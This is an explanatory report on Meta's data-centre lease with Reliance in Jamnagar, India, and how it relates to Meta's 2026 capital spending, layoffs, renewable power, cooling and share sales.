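# Meta's 2026 AI infrastructure spending, job cuts and overseas leasing: the Reliance data centre deal in India

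## What Meta agreed with Reliance in June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Reliance Industries, India's largest private-sector company, announced that it would build a data centre in Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, and lease capacity there to Meta Platforms, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Reliance's *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026), the first phase will have a capacity of 168 megawatts (MW) and will be the first data centre capacity in India that a landlord builds to Meta's own specification. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs a few weeks earlier, and it has forecast capital spending of up to $145 billion for 2026. Press reports have often mentioned these facts together without showing a link between them.

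### The two companies

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but its apps need a very large number of computers. Meta's *Santosh Janardhan*, a profile of its head of infrastructure, describes teams that develop and run the hardware, networks, software and data centres under all of its services. Those services reach over 3 billion people a day, according to AI Infra Summit's *Santosh Janardhan*, a conference biography of the same executive, and Meta wants to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity this decade (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW). Companies that run data centres on this scale are called hyperscalers. The other familiar ones, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent much of their computing to outside customers, whereas Meta has built its fleet mainly for its own products.

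Reliance grew through oil refining and petrochemicals, and now also has large retail, media and telecoms businesses. It had revenue of $124.0 billion and net profit of $10.1 billion in the year to March 2026. Its mobile and broadband arm, Jio, had 524 million users by June, according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026). The group spent $15.2 billion on capital projects in that financial year, about a tenth of the top of Meta's capital spending forecast for 2026.

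Data centres are a newer business for Reliance. It took a one-third share in an Indian data-centre venture with the investor Brookfield and the American operator Digital Realty. In 2025 it set up Reliance Intelligence to sell AI computing and services to Indian consumers, companies and government bodies. In February 2026 it committed about $110 billion to investments meant to make India an AI hub, according to the Reuters report *Meta deepens partnership with Ambani's Reliance with AI data centre* (Kaur, Parmar and Monnappa, 2026).

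Reliance Intelligence is also building a project in Jamnagar that is separate from the one for Meta. The first 120 MW of that project, which Reliance describes as a "sovereign" computing base for India, are due by the end of 2026. The 168 MW for Meta are due later.

### What a megawatt of data centre is

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Operators give its size in megawatts because electrical power, more than floor space, limits how many machines it can run. Kaur and colleagues compared the 168 MW at Jamnagar with the needs of about 150,000 homes. That works out at an average of 1.1 kilowatts per home, close to what an American household uses. An average Indian home uses far less, so the same power would supply many more homes there.

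A data centre's building and computers are separate assets, often with separate owners. The shell, transformers and cooling plant last for decades, while the servers last a few years. AI servers hold accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, and usually cost more than the building around them. "Leasing capacity" can therefore mean that the landlord provides finished halls with power and cooling and the tenant installs the servers, or that the landlord supplies the servers too and charges for their use.

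Companies divide their costs in a similar way. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last, such as land, buildings and servers. A company pays for them early but spreads the cost over their working life in its accounts. Operating expenditure covers running costs such as electricity, repairs and wages. Rent often counts as operating expenditure, but accountants treat some leases much like purchases made with borrowed money. The same building can therefore appear in different places in Meta's accounts, depending on the contract.

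The difference between training and inference also matters for Jamnagar. Training is the long computation that makes an AI model, and inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it something. Inference benefits from being near users because the answer has less distance to travel, while training can happen wherever there is enough power and chips are available.

### The terms

Reliance will do nearly all of the physical work. It will design and build the data centre, manage the utilities, supply renewable power, connect the network and provide what it calls "fully managed operational services". It promised to deliver the 168 MW within two years, or by about June 2028 if that period began with the announcement. Only Reliance gave this timeline. Kaur and colleagues reported that Meta gave no target date, and TechRepublic's *Meta Taps Reliance for First India AI Data Center*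 (2026) listed the timeline among the details still missing.

Meta (2026) announced that it would lease the facility's capacity, with options to scale, and cover the full cost of the energy and water the facility needs. The plan is to use renewable electricity and desalinated seawater. Because Meta pays for power on top of the rent, it probably also bears much of the risk that power prices will rise. On the same day, Meta announced separate contracts with two other Indian suppliers for nearly 1 GW of wind and solar capacity.

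The two companies described a built-to-suit lease, in which the landlord builds to one tenant's requirements and the tenant then pays to use the result. Meta called the deal an "investment" several times, but neither company described Meta as buying land, a building or a share in the project. A landlord who builds this way usually wants a long commitment, because a building designed for one company's equipment is harder to let to anyone else. The two-year delivery date and the end-to-end service list are consistent with such a commitment, but they don't show how long it is.

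Sources describe the lease differently, so it is not certain that Meta will rent the whole site. Reliance wrote that Meta "will lease capacity from the facility", which could mean part or all of it. TNW's *Meta signs its first India data-centre deal* (2026) says Meta is leasing the data centre itself, and Outlook Business' *Meta Platforms partners Reliance Industries to build its first AI-ready data centre* says it is leasing 168 MW. Meta used both kinds of wording on the same page, first writing of "168 MW capacity, which Meta will lease" and later of leasing capacity "at" a new Reliance data centre. *Reliance Industries Limited* (2026), by Reliance's lawyers Khaitan & Co, also describes a 168 MW data centre that Meta will lease.

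Meta and Reliance both use the phrase "lease capacity" in their statements, which are the primary sources, so it is the safer wording to repeat. Meta is still probably taking all of the first phase, because Reliance is building it for Meta, neither company named another tenant, and Meta would be unlikely to agree to pay the energy and water bill of a shared facility. The companies may have used the looser phrase only because the 168 MW is a first phase, in which case Meta would be renting all of that phase and part of whatever Reliance eventually builds. Without the contract, this remains an inference.

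### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company disclosed the total value of the lease, the annual rent or the rate per megawatt. They also didn't disclose the length of the lease, the terms for renewing or ending it, or the date when payments begin. Without at least the rent and the length, nobody outside the two companies can say how large Meta's obligation is. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026), the law firm that advised Meta, called the project one of the largest data centre developments in India, but the firm was announcing its own work and describing the project's size rather than its price.

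The companies also gave no capacity in megawatts, price or deadline for the option to scale, which Meta called both "an option" and "options". An option normally allows its holder to expand but doesn't require it to. Any figure above 168 MW for Meta's commitment at Jamnagar would therefore be a guess, even though Reliance plans a far bigger campus.

Neither company said who will buy the servers, which also matters a great deal. Reliance's list of services runs from design to daily operation but doesn't include servers or chips. When Reliance told its shareholders about its own 120 MW nine days later, it named the Nvidia chips it was installing. Meta has teams that develop its own hardware, so presumably it will bring its own machines and Reliance will provide the halls, power and upkeep. If so, rent will be only part of what Jamnagar costs Meta, perhaps the smaller part, and the servers will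 be added to Meta's capital spending as it buys them. There is some doubt about this because the term "managed operational services" is vague.

The workloads are also unknown. TechRepublic observed that Meta had not named the models or services that would use the facility. Meta stressed its Indian users and wrote of bringing its products and AI capabilities closer to them, which suggests inference and the ordinary running of its apps. Reliance wrote that the site would serve Meta's global infrastructure, both its core business and its AI computing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in both announcements that it would help the company "scale our AI infrastructure globally". That could include training or serving users in other countries. The two descriptions are compatible, since a hyperscaler can shift work between sites and change its plans later.

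The 168 MW could be the power that reaches the computers, or it could be everything the site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Neither company specified which. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, Meta's counsel on the transaction, wrote of several buildings with a "critical load capacity of 168 MW". Critical load ordinarily means the power for computing equipment that must never lose supply. On that reading, the whole site would need more. If cooling and losses added a fifth, for example, the total would be about 200 MW. The firm's notice is fairly good evidence for this reading because the firm worked on the deal, though the notice is not an engineering document.

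### Earlier dealings between Meta and Reliance

The lease is the latest of several deals. In 2020 Meta, then named Facebook, paid $5.7 billion for 9.99% of Jio Platforms, the Reliance subsidiary that holds the Jio telecoms and digital businesses. That price valued the whole company at about $57 billion. The investment has probably done well. Jio Platforms listed on the stock market in the last week of October 2026 and was worth almost $137 billion on its first day, according to managers on the results call (Reliance Industries, *Webcast & Transcript*, 2026). A 9.99% stake would have been worth about $13.7 billion at that price, although Meta's share may have shrunk if Jio issued new stock.

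In March 2025, Dey and Shah (2025), in *OpenAI, Meta in talks with Reliance for AI partnerships, The Information reports*, relayed a report that Reliance had discussed running models from Meta and OpenAI in a three-gigawatt data centre it planned in Jamnagar. Meta declined to comment. These talks weren't necessarily the start of the 2026 lease, because running Meta's models on Reliance's computers for Indian customers differs from renting Meta a building. They do show that Reliance was looking for American AI companies to use the campus more than a year before it announced one as a tenant.

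In 2025, the partnership produced a joint venture that adapts Llama, Meta's family of openly downloadable AI models, for Indian businesses. Reliance owns 70% and Meta 30%, according to Hogan Lovells (2025), the law firm that advised Meta, and together they initially committed about 8.55 billion rupees, or roughly $100 million at the exchange rate of the time. If each partner paid in proportion to its ownership, Meta put in about $30 million, far less than the $5.7 billion of 2020.

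Meta owns shares in Jio Platforms and in the joint venture, but the parent company, Reliance Industries, announced that it would build the Jamnagar data centre. As the companies have described it, neither holding gives Meta a stake in the new site. Meta's older investments help explain why it chose a landlord it knew, but neither company has disclosed that they reduce its rent.

### The lease beside the spending and the job cuts

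Neither company mentioned Meta's job cuts or its $145 billion forecast when announcing the lease. The forecast covers capital spending across Meta in 2026, while the lease is for a single site that Reliance has until about mid-2028 to deliver. Tenants ordinarily start paying rent when they get the space, so unless Meta agreed to pay in advance, the wages it saved in 2026 are not going straight into rent at Jamnagar, and much of the site's cost may fall outside that year's capital spending.

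The lease, the spending and the job cuts may still be more loosely connected. Meta may have cut its payroll to make room for computing costs in general, of which Jamnagar would be a small and fairly late part. It may also lease buildings abroad partly so that someone else pays for construction and it can spend its own money on servers. Or the job cuts may have had separate causes, and the lease may have followed a few weeks later only because long negotiations happened to end in June.

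## How the Jamnagar site is to be built, powered and cooled

Reliance has until about mid-2028 to hand over the 168 MW, and it already controls more of what a data centre needs than most landlords do. At Jamnagar, on the southern shore of the Gulf of Kutch, it runs the world's largest oil refinery, with its own jetties, power plants and desalination units. It also has a 5,000-acre complex there for making solar panels and batteries. The clean electricity it has promised Meta will probably come from a solar project across the gulf, but at the end of October 2026 Reliance could not yet confirm that the first panel there was in place.

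### Land and construction

Data Center Map's directory entry *Meta Jamnagar* places the site inside the refinery complex and lists it as planned, but says the exact location is not public. Building there saves Reliance the time needed to assemble land, and the company has moved heavy equipment through the area for decades. It still has to build the halls and a substation, and install transformers, backup power and cooling plant, before a tenant can bring in servers. Large transformers often take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct, so two years is a demanding schedule even on land the builder owns.

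Reliance has since largely clarified who buys the servers. On its results call of 30 October 2026, the chief financial officer, V. Srikanth, told analysts that the group was building a site for "one of the hyperscalers". According to Reliance's published transcript, he said the hyperscaler would pay for the GPUs and Reliance would pay for the buildings, electricity and telecoms. He didn't name the customer, and Reliance also works with Google at Jamnagar, but the description fits the Meta lease closely. He gave no construction milestone.

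### The rest of the campus

After Reliance's results for the September quarter of 2025, Outlook Money reported that the group was setting up a gigawatt-scale data centre in Jamnagar with Google Cloud, to run entirely on renewable energy. Meta described the campus as one of the largest in the world. The part nearest completion is much smaller than the planned campus and is behind schedule.

Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) reported that in June Akash Ambani, who heads Jio, gave shareholders the end-of-2026 date for Reliance's own first 120 MW. But on the October call, Srikanth said that Reliance was completing 44 MW, which would take another four to six months, and was thinking about "another 120-megawatt" that would "take some time". That would put completion of the 44 MW between the end of February and the end of April 2027.

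The 44 MW is probably the first part of the 120 MW promised in June, although the word "another" leaves some doubt. In its speech to shareholders, which FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026) printed in full, Reliance compared its initial batch of chips to more than 75,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick. It compared the full 120 MW to more than 200,000. By that ratio, the initial batch would need about 45 MW. If the 44 MW is part of the 120 MW, Reliance will deliver roughly a third of the promised capacity a few months late, and the rest later still.

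Meta's 168 MW, the 44 MW and the 120 MW that is still only planned add up to 332 MW. The delay is a modest warning for Meta, because Reliance is taking longer than it expected on a site about a quarter the size of Meta's. But the delay may be due to the supply of chips, which Reliance has to buy for its own site but apparently not for Meta's.

### Electricity from Kutch

Reliance Industries promised Meta renewable power without naming the plant that will generate it. The most likely source is its solar project in Kutch, the arid district across the gulf. According to Business Today's *Reliance AGM 2026* (2026), Anant Ambani, another member of the controlling family, said the hub would combine solar panels with batteries to provide electricity round the clock. The project covers 550,000 acres, or about 2,200 square kilometres, according to the speech printed by FinTech BizNews. When complete,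 it is meant to generate over 40 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, around 3% of India's electricity requirement. Reliance has awarded contracts for a dedicated transmission line from Kutch to Jamnagar, and construction has begun. Reliance expressly linked the Kutch supply to its own AI site, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that Kutch will also supply Meta's.

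Running continuously for a year, Meta's 168 MW load would use 1.47 TWh, less than 4% of the output Reliance expects from Kutch. At the 200 MW that the whole site might draw, the total would be 1.75 TWh. Actual use could be lower because servers don't always run at full power.

Panels produce nothing at night and less than their rated power for most of the day, so they average perhaps 20 to 25% of it over a year. Reliance would therefore need about 670 to 840 MW of panels to generate 1.47 TWh. It aims to install 55 MW of panels and 150 megawatt-hours (MWh) of batteries a day during the busiest phase of construction. At that pace, the panels for Meta would take about two weeks to install.

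Providing enough battery storage is harder. The site would use about 4,030 MWh a day. If solar panels powered it directly for ten hours, batteries would have to supply the other fourteen, which would take about 2,350 MWh, or 58% of the day's use, before allowing for energy lost in charging and discharging. If Reliance installs panels and batteries in the same proportion as its daily targets, the batteries could hold between 45 and 57% of what the panels produce in an average day. That is nearly enough for a steady load in clear weather, with nothing in reserve. During the monsoon, when cloud can cover western India for days, batteries sized for one night would run down and the panels could not recharge them.

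All of this is still to come. Karan Suri, answering for the new energy business on the October call, would not say that the first module had been installed, though project work had picked up pace. He expected the transmission connection in the first quarter of 2027, with panels ready to use it. In June Reliance told shareholders that the first phase of its battery factory would start up in 2026, but in October Suri said he expected battery packs and containers to be assembled in the first half of 2027 and cell production to start between June and December of that year. Reliance could buy cells from other makers in the meantime.

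Reliance's own 44 MW may therefore open before Kutch can supply it in full. Meta's site has more time. Even if the transmission line is a year late, it will be finished before mid-2028, and by then Kutch should be producing far more than 168 MW on a sunny afternoon. It is much less certain that Kutch will have enough batteries to supply Meta at night while also supplying Reliance's own data centres and planned green hydrogen plants.

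### Meta's contracts with CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy

Meta's own renewable contracts in India are separate from the data centre's power supply. CleanMax, an Indian renewable developer, will build 837 MW of wind and solar projects in Rajasthan and Karnataka. Fourth Partner Energy will build and own another 88 MW across Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh. None of the projects is in Gujarat, the state where Jamnagar is located.

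Distance alone would not rule out a supply to Jamnagar, because India runs a single synchronised grid and a company can contract for power from a wind farm in Karnataka and pay to have it delivered to a data centre in Gujarat. Meta has not described such an arrangement. It will buy all of the "environmental attributes" of the CleanMax projects, according to Argus Media's *Meta, CleanMax partner on 900MW renewables in India* (2026), and it has the same terms with Fourth Partner. KNN India explained that these attributes are in effect renewable energy certificates. Each certificate records that a generator put one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity into the grid. Only the certificate's owner can claim that megawatt-hour as clean, even if someone else buys the electricity.

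The companies have disclosed no physical or contractual arrangement for the 925 MW to power Jamnagar. The contracts will give Meta certificates to set against its electricity use. Meta may use some of them for other purposes, since it also intends the contracts to address its "value chain emissions" in the region, which are those of its suppliers and others it does business with.

Over a year, the certificates could easily cover the data centre's electricity use. If the wind and solar projects average 25 to 30% of their rated output, 925 MW yields 2.0 to 2.4 TWh. That is 1.4 to 1.65 times the 1.47 TWh that 168 MW would use. Even if the whole site used 1.75 TWh, there would be some left over. The projects would need to average only about 18% to match the 1.47 TWh.

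It is debatable how much the certificates reduce emissions. Outlook Business reported that the CleanMax projects support Meta's efforts to add new generation, and new wind and solar plants do displace coal. India's grid emits very roughly 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 2.0 to 2.4 TWh a year could avoid around 1.5 million tonnes annually. But Meta can claim that reduction only if the plants would not have been built without it. Indian developers are already building wind and solar quickly, and certificates there usually sell for a small fraction of the price of the power. A long contract with a rich buyer can still help a developer borrow. Without the contract terms, it isn't possible to tell whether the plants depended on Meta's money or would have been built anyway for a lower return.

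### Why a yearly surplus leaves dirty hours

A data centre's demand is nearly flat through the day and night, but the output of 925 MW of wind and solar varies widely. Meta gave no split between the two, so this example assumes that each makes up half. At noon on a clear day, the solar half might produce 370 MW, more than twice what Jamnagar needs. On a calm evening, the panels produce nothing and the wind half might produce 70 MW, leaving about 100 MW to come from other sources. The annual total counts the noon surplus against the evening shortage, but the power stations that run in the evening still burn coal.

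Seasons widen the gap, because wind in western and southern India is strongest during the summer monsoon and weakens in the following months. Grid operators have also at times told solar plants in Rajasthan to cut their output because the transmission lines out of the state were full, and a plant that has to switch off earns no certificates for that hour.

The batteries in Kutch therefore matter more for Jamnagar than the certificates, because they are the only part of the announced plans that would store clean power for the hours when the site would otherwise lack it. When they run out, the rest of the site's power must come from the public grid or Reliance's own generators. Gujarat has more wind and solar capacity than almost any other Indian state, but it also has some of the country's largest coal plants, including those at Mundra on the Kutch coast. The refinery's power plants also burn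 fuel, and neither company has ruled out using them as backup for the data centre.

Running the site entirely on average Indian grid power would cause about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or about 100,000 tonnes for each tenth of its electricity that came from the grid, whatever certificates Meta held. The companies' claim that renewable energy will power the site is believable for sunny hours. For nights and the monsoon, it depends on batteries that Reliance has yet to install, and on whether the companies mean that renewables will supply the site every hour or match its total use over a year. Meta's stated goal of "matching" its operations with clean energy suggests the yearly total.

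### Cooling with desalinated seawater

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At full load, the cooling plant at Jamnagar would have to remove 168 MW of heat continuously, in a place where summer temperatures often pass 35°C.

The companies have said the site will be cooled with desalinated seawater, but not what machinery it will use. One possibility is evaporative cooling, in which warm water trickles through a tower and part of it evaporates, carrying the heat away. This saves electricity because mechanical chillers run less, but the tower needs constant refilling. It also works less well in humid air, so a coastal site would probably still need chillers in the monsoon. The alternative is to recirculate the water in sealed pipes and use chillers for all the cooling, which takes far less water but more electricity. Meta pays for both water and electricity, so the choice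 will affect its costs.

If Reliance cools the site by evaporation, it might need 1.5 to 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat. For 168 MW, that is 6,000 to 7,300 cubic metres a day, or two to three Olympic swimming pools. Saurashtra, the peninsula on which Jamnagar stands, is dry, depends heavily on the monsoon and pipes in river water from the Narmada, hundreds of kilometres away. Drawing that much from the local supply would be a serious burden. Reliance listed "water availability" among the location's advantages, which in practice must refer to seawater.

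Desalination makes the claim about water fairly strong, and it takes little energy. Reverse osmosis, the usual method, forces seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt, and uses about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. At the volumes above, that requires roughly 1 MW of continuous power, well under 1% of the computing load. Reliance could also use the distillation units that serve its refinery. Those run mainly on heat, which the refinery has plenty of, but the data centre's cooling would then depend on an oil refinery.

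Brine is the more difficult problem. A reverse osmosis plant typically turns 40 to 45% of its seawater intake into fresh water and discharges the rest with nearly all the salt, at about 1.7 to 1.8 times the original concentration. Meta's site would produce some 7,000 to 11,000 cubic metres of brine a day. That would disperse quickly in the open ocean, but the Gulf of Kutch is shallow and already saltier than the ocean, and a marine national park with coral reefs and mangroves runs along the Jamnagar coast. The harm would depend largely on where the outfall is and how well it mixes the brine with seawater. The refinery's desalination plants produce many times the fresh water that Meta would need, so the data centre would make an existing discharge somewhat larger. The companies gave no figures for water or brine when they announced the lease, so their sustainability claim covers the fresh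 water they will save but not the effect on the gulf.

### Fibre and undersea cables

Reliance will connect the site through Jio's fibre, and it named the landing stations on India's west coast, where undersea cables come ashore, as another advantage of the site. Most of these stations are in Mumbai, nearly 500 km away in a straight line and about 800 km overland. Light in glass fibre covers 800 km in about 4 milliseconds, so a round trip to Mumbai would take about 8 milliseconds, compared with about 150 for a round trip to the United States over 15,000 km of cable each way.

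That saving helps with ordinary app traffic, where loading a single screen can require several exchanges between phone and server. It matters less for a chatbot, which may take seconds to generate a reply. Meta's promise to bring its AI "closer" to Indian users is therefore a better argument for running Instagram and WhatsApp from Jamnagar than for running large AI models there. The site's power and space are more likely reasons to run the models there.

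Traffic between Jamnagar and Meta's data centres abroad will need undersea capacity, for which Meta pointed to Project Waterworth, its plan for the world's longest subsea cable system. Meta announced the project in 2025 as a cable of more than 50,000 km linking the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and other countries. A route past South Africa would avoid the Red Sea, where most cables between India and Europe run and where fighting continued in the autumn of 2026. But when Meta announced the lease, it did not name a landing point near Jamnagar or say that the data centre's opening depended on the cable. Jio's overland fibre to existing landing stations would be enough to put the site into service, and Waterworth could add capacity once it is ready.

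## What the $145 billion figure measures and how Meta pays for it

Reliance is paying for the buildings at Jamnagar, so the $145 billion that Meta may spend on capital projects in 2026 does not include their construction cost. That figure is the top of a range that Meta has changed three times since January. Meta's advertising business still generates enough cash to cover most of the spending, but it fell short in the third quarter, and Meta has begun to sell shares.

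### What the forecast includes

Meta's guidance, or published forecast, for capital expenditure covers its purchases of property and equipment and the principal it repays on finance leases, which resemble purchases. Meta (2026) explained in its second-quarter results that it counts both because both are ways of obtaining equipment it needs. The guidance excludes ordinary rent. The lease repayments have been small so far, at $2.5 billion of the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025 and about the same share in the first half of 2026.

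The $145 billion is also not a separate fund for AI. When Meta (2026) gave its first forecast for the year, it attributed the growth in spending to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its division for building advanced AI models, and to its "core business", its apps and their advertising, but did not divide the money between the two. A clean division may not exist, since the same accelerators can train a model one month and help choose adverts the next.

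Meta publishes a separate forecast for its total expenses, which is easy to confuse with its capital spending forecast because the numbers are close. In January it expected expenses of $162-169 billion for 2026. In July it raised the lower end to $165 billion to include $2.4 billion of legal charges. Total expenses include wages, electricity, rent and computing that Meta buys from other companies' clouds. They also include depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment Meta owns over the years it is used. If Meta buys a server for $300,000 and uses it for five years, the full $300,000 counts as capital spending in the year of purchase, and $60,000 counts as an expense in each of the five years. Adding the two forecasts together would count some of the money twice.

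### How the range moved during 2026

In January, Meta forecast capital spending of $115-135 billion. In April, Meta (2026) raised both ends of that range by $10 billion, to $125-145 billion, because of higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", extra data centre costs for capacity it would need in later years. Higher prices therefore probably account for more than half of the increase, and that part of the spending buys no additional computing. Meta didn't name the components, but memory chips are the most likely, because AI companies had been buying them faster than manufacturers could make them.

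The top of the range has been $145 billion since April. In July Meta raised the bottom to $130 billion, calling this a narrowing of the range and giving no reason for it in its results. In October it raised the bottom again, to $135 billion. The middle of the range has risen from $125 billion in January to $140 billion, so quoting only "$145 billion" leaves out most of the change and slightly overstates what Meta is likely to spend.

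Companies normally narrow their forecasts as the year runs out, but Meta's actual spending suggests that this was not the only reason it narrowed its own. Meta spent $19.8 billion in the first quarter and $31.1 billion in the second. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts third-quarter spending at $34.9 billion, which brings the nine-month total to $85.8 billion. To meet its forecast, Meta would have to spend $49-59 billion in the fourth quarter, about 40-70% more than in the third.

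Meta has already made a jump of that kind this year, when its second-quarter spending was 57% higher than its first. Large server deliveries can also arrive in a single month. Still, a total in the lower half of the range looks more likely than $145 billion.

### Comparison with 2025 and with other companies

Meta's capital spending was $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025. Its range for 2026 is 1.9 to 2 times the 2025 figure. Revenue has grown much more slowly, so capital spending rose from 24% of revenue in 2024 to 36% in 2025. If fourth-quarter revenue is within the $73-76 billion Meta expects, the share for 2026 will be 52% to 57%.

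After Meta's October 2025 results, Newsday reported that analysts expected about $97 billion for 2026. Newsday called this "expenses", but Meta's total expenses for 2025 were already heading well above that, so the figure must refer to capital spending. The middle of Meta's current range is 44% higher than that forecast.

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, entered 2026 planning to spend more than Meta, about $200 billion and $175-185 billion respectively. Gerut cited an estimate by Melissa Otto, a research head at S&P Global, that technology companies' infrastructure spending would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, it will account for about 18% of the total in both years, which means its spending is growing about as fast as the industry's. But cloud customers pay directly for much of what its rivals build, while Meta has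 so far had to recover nearly all of the cost through advertising.

Otto expected the industry to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta kept its share, it would spend a little over $210 billion, but that figure is extrapolated from an analyst's industry total and is not guidance from Meta. Meta's existing commitments are firmer evidence that its spending will stay high. Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, cited a Reuters figure of about $825 billion for Meta's future spending commitments. Meta has at most $59 billion of capital spending left in its 2026 forecast, so nearly all of those commitments must fall in later years or outside capital spending.

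### Cash from advertising

Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue in 2025, or just under 98%. The share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, when advertising revenue reached $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each.

Cash from operations is the money Meta has left after paying wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs. Free cash flow is that amount minus capital spending. The table shows all three in billions of dollars.

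| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 |
| First, 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second, 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Third, 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Meta's cash from operations rose by $2.8 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but its capital spending rose by $15.5 billion. Almazora called the result Meta's first shortfall in more than a decade.

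Free cash flow will almost certainly be worse in the fourth quarter. If operations bring in $36 billion, as they did a year earlier, and capital spending is within the forecast, it will be between minus $13 billion and minus $23 billion. On the same assumption, operations would still pay for 92-98% of Meta's capital spending in 2026 as a whole. The remaining gap is small, but it has opened quickly and would widen if spending rose by 50% in 2027.

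Free cash flow also has to cover dividends and taxes related to employees' share awards. In the second quarter, Meta's free cash flow was $784 million, but it paid $1.35 billion in dividends and $4.3 billion in these taxes. Meta was therefore already paying out more than it took in before its free cash flow turned negative.

Meta has freed up some of the money by stopping share buybacks. It spent about $26 billion on them in 2025 but made none between October 2025 and June 2026. It also paid $3.5 billion less in income tax in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Gerut reported that Meta would move investment away from Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division, which lost $19.2 billion in 2025. Even closing the division would save only about $4-5 billion a quarter, roughly a tenth of what Meta expects to spend on capital projects in the fourth quarter.

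### Debt

Meta owed $28.8 billion in long-term debt at the end of 2024. It raised $29.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which took the total to $83.7 billion. The debt had fallen slightly to $80.9 billion by the end of September, according to Almazora. Meta held $82.5 billion in cash and securities then.

Meta could therefore repay all of its long-term debt from its savings, which few companies with this much debt can do. But the savings no longer grow without borrowing. They rose by $9.1 billion in the second quarter only because Meta borrowed $24.9 billion, and fell by $7.8 billion in the third. At the rate implied for the fourth quarter, Meta would use up its savings in a year or two unless it borrowed more or issued new shares.

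### Selling shares

On 26 October 2026 Meta announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion from investors, which Almazora described as the largest share sale in its history. Meta launched two sales immediately and planned a larger one for 2027.

One of the immediate sales was of Class A shares, the ordinary kind that the public can buy. Meta raised the offering from $22.5 billion to $25 billion, dpa-AFX reported in *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026). Investors bought 40 million shares at $625 each, but Meta does not get the money straight away because this was a forward sale. In a forward sale, banks can borrow existing shares and sell them to investors, and the company later issues new shares to the banks in return for the cash. Meta expects about $24.9 billion when these agreements settle, which must happen by 19 November 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25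 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

The other immediate sale raised $12.5 billion from mandatory convertible preferred shares, which normally pay a fixed dividend for a few years and then convert into ordinary shares. Meta said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", so it could spend them on something other than AI.

The remaining $60 billion depends on a new kind of share. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, most of which Zuckerberg controls, carry ten. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing to shareholders, the company will create non-voting Class C shares on 19 January 2027 and give every shareholder one for each share they own. This distribution raises no money because it only divides the same company into more shares. Meta can then sell additional Class C shares on the market, a few at a time, without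 reducing anyone's voting power. Almazora reported that the timing and terms of those sales were not final.

At $625 a share, Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion, so $95 billion is around 6% of the company. Existing shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of Meta. Most of the new money is for 2027 and after, so share sales will pay for little of the 2026 spending. Meta will receive only the $12.5 billion from preferred shares before the end of the year, unless it settles the forward agreements early.

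The October sales may be the first of a longer series. A Meta filing described a potential need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). The headline of Rijo's *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (2026) presents this as something Meta "must" do as soon as the autumn of 2026. A potential need is less certain, because it depends on plans that Meta could still cut. Meta could also borrow much of any larger sum.

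Some of the buyers may be Meta's own suppliers. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) reported interest from the three chip companies, which Almazora put at up to $5 billion of Class A shares combined. Suppliers that invest in a customer help to finance their own sales, so their interest is weaker evidence of confidence in Meta than the same money from a pension fund. Even the full $5 billion would be only about a seventh of Meta's capital spending in the third quarter.

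Meta's share sale is not a sign of unusual weakness, because other companies are raising money in similar ways. Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares in June, and SpaceX arranged about $40 billion of financing under which an investment firm's affiliate will buy AI chips and lease them to SpaceX. Meta's sale does mean that advertising profits alone no longer seem sufficient even to some of the richest companies in the industry.

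### Zuckerberg's control of the decision

Shareholders who dislike the plan have little power to vote it down. Zuckerberg's holding companies, which have 56.1% of the votes, approved the Class C shares in writing on 20 October, and Meta needed no other shareholder's consent. Rijo puts Zuckerberg's total voting power at 60.6%.

Zuckerberg agreed to limits on selling the Class C shares he receives. According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), he can freely sell 20% of them, but for each additional share he sells, he generally has to give up a corresponding amount of voting power. That restriction lifts on 2.5% of his original Class C shares each quarter, as long as he keeps a full-time leading role. Almazora noted that the freely sellable 20% would let Zuckerberg pay a possible California tax on billionaires without losing control of Meta. Meta would receive none of the money from his sales.

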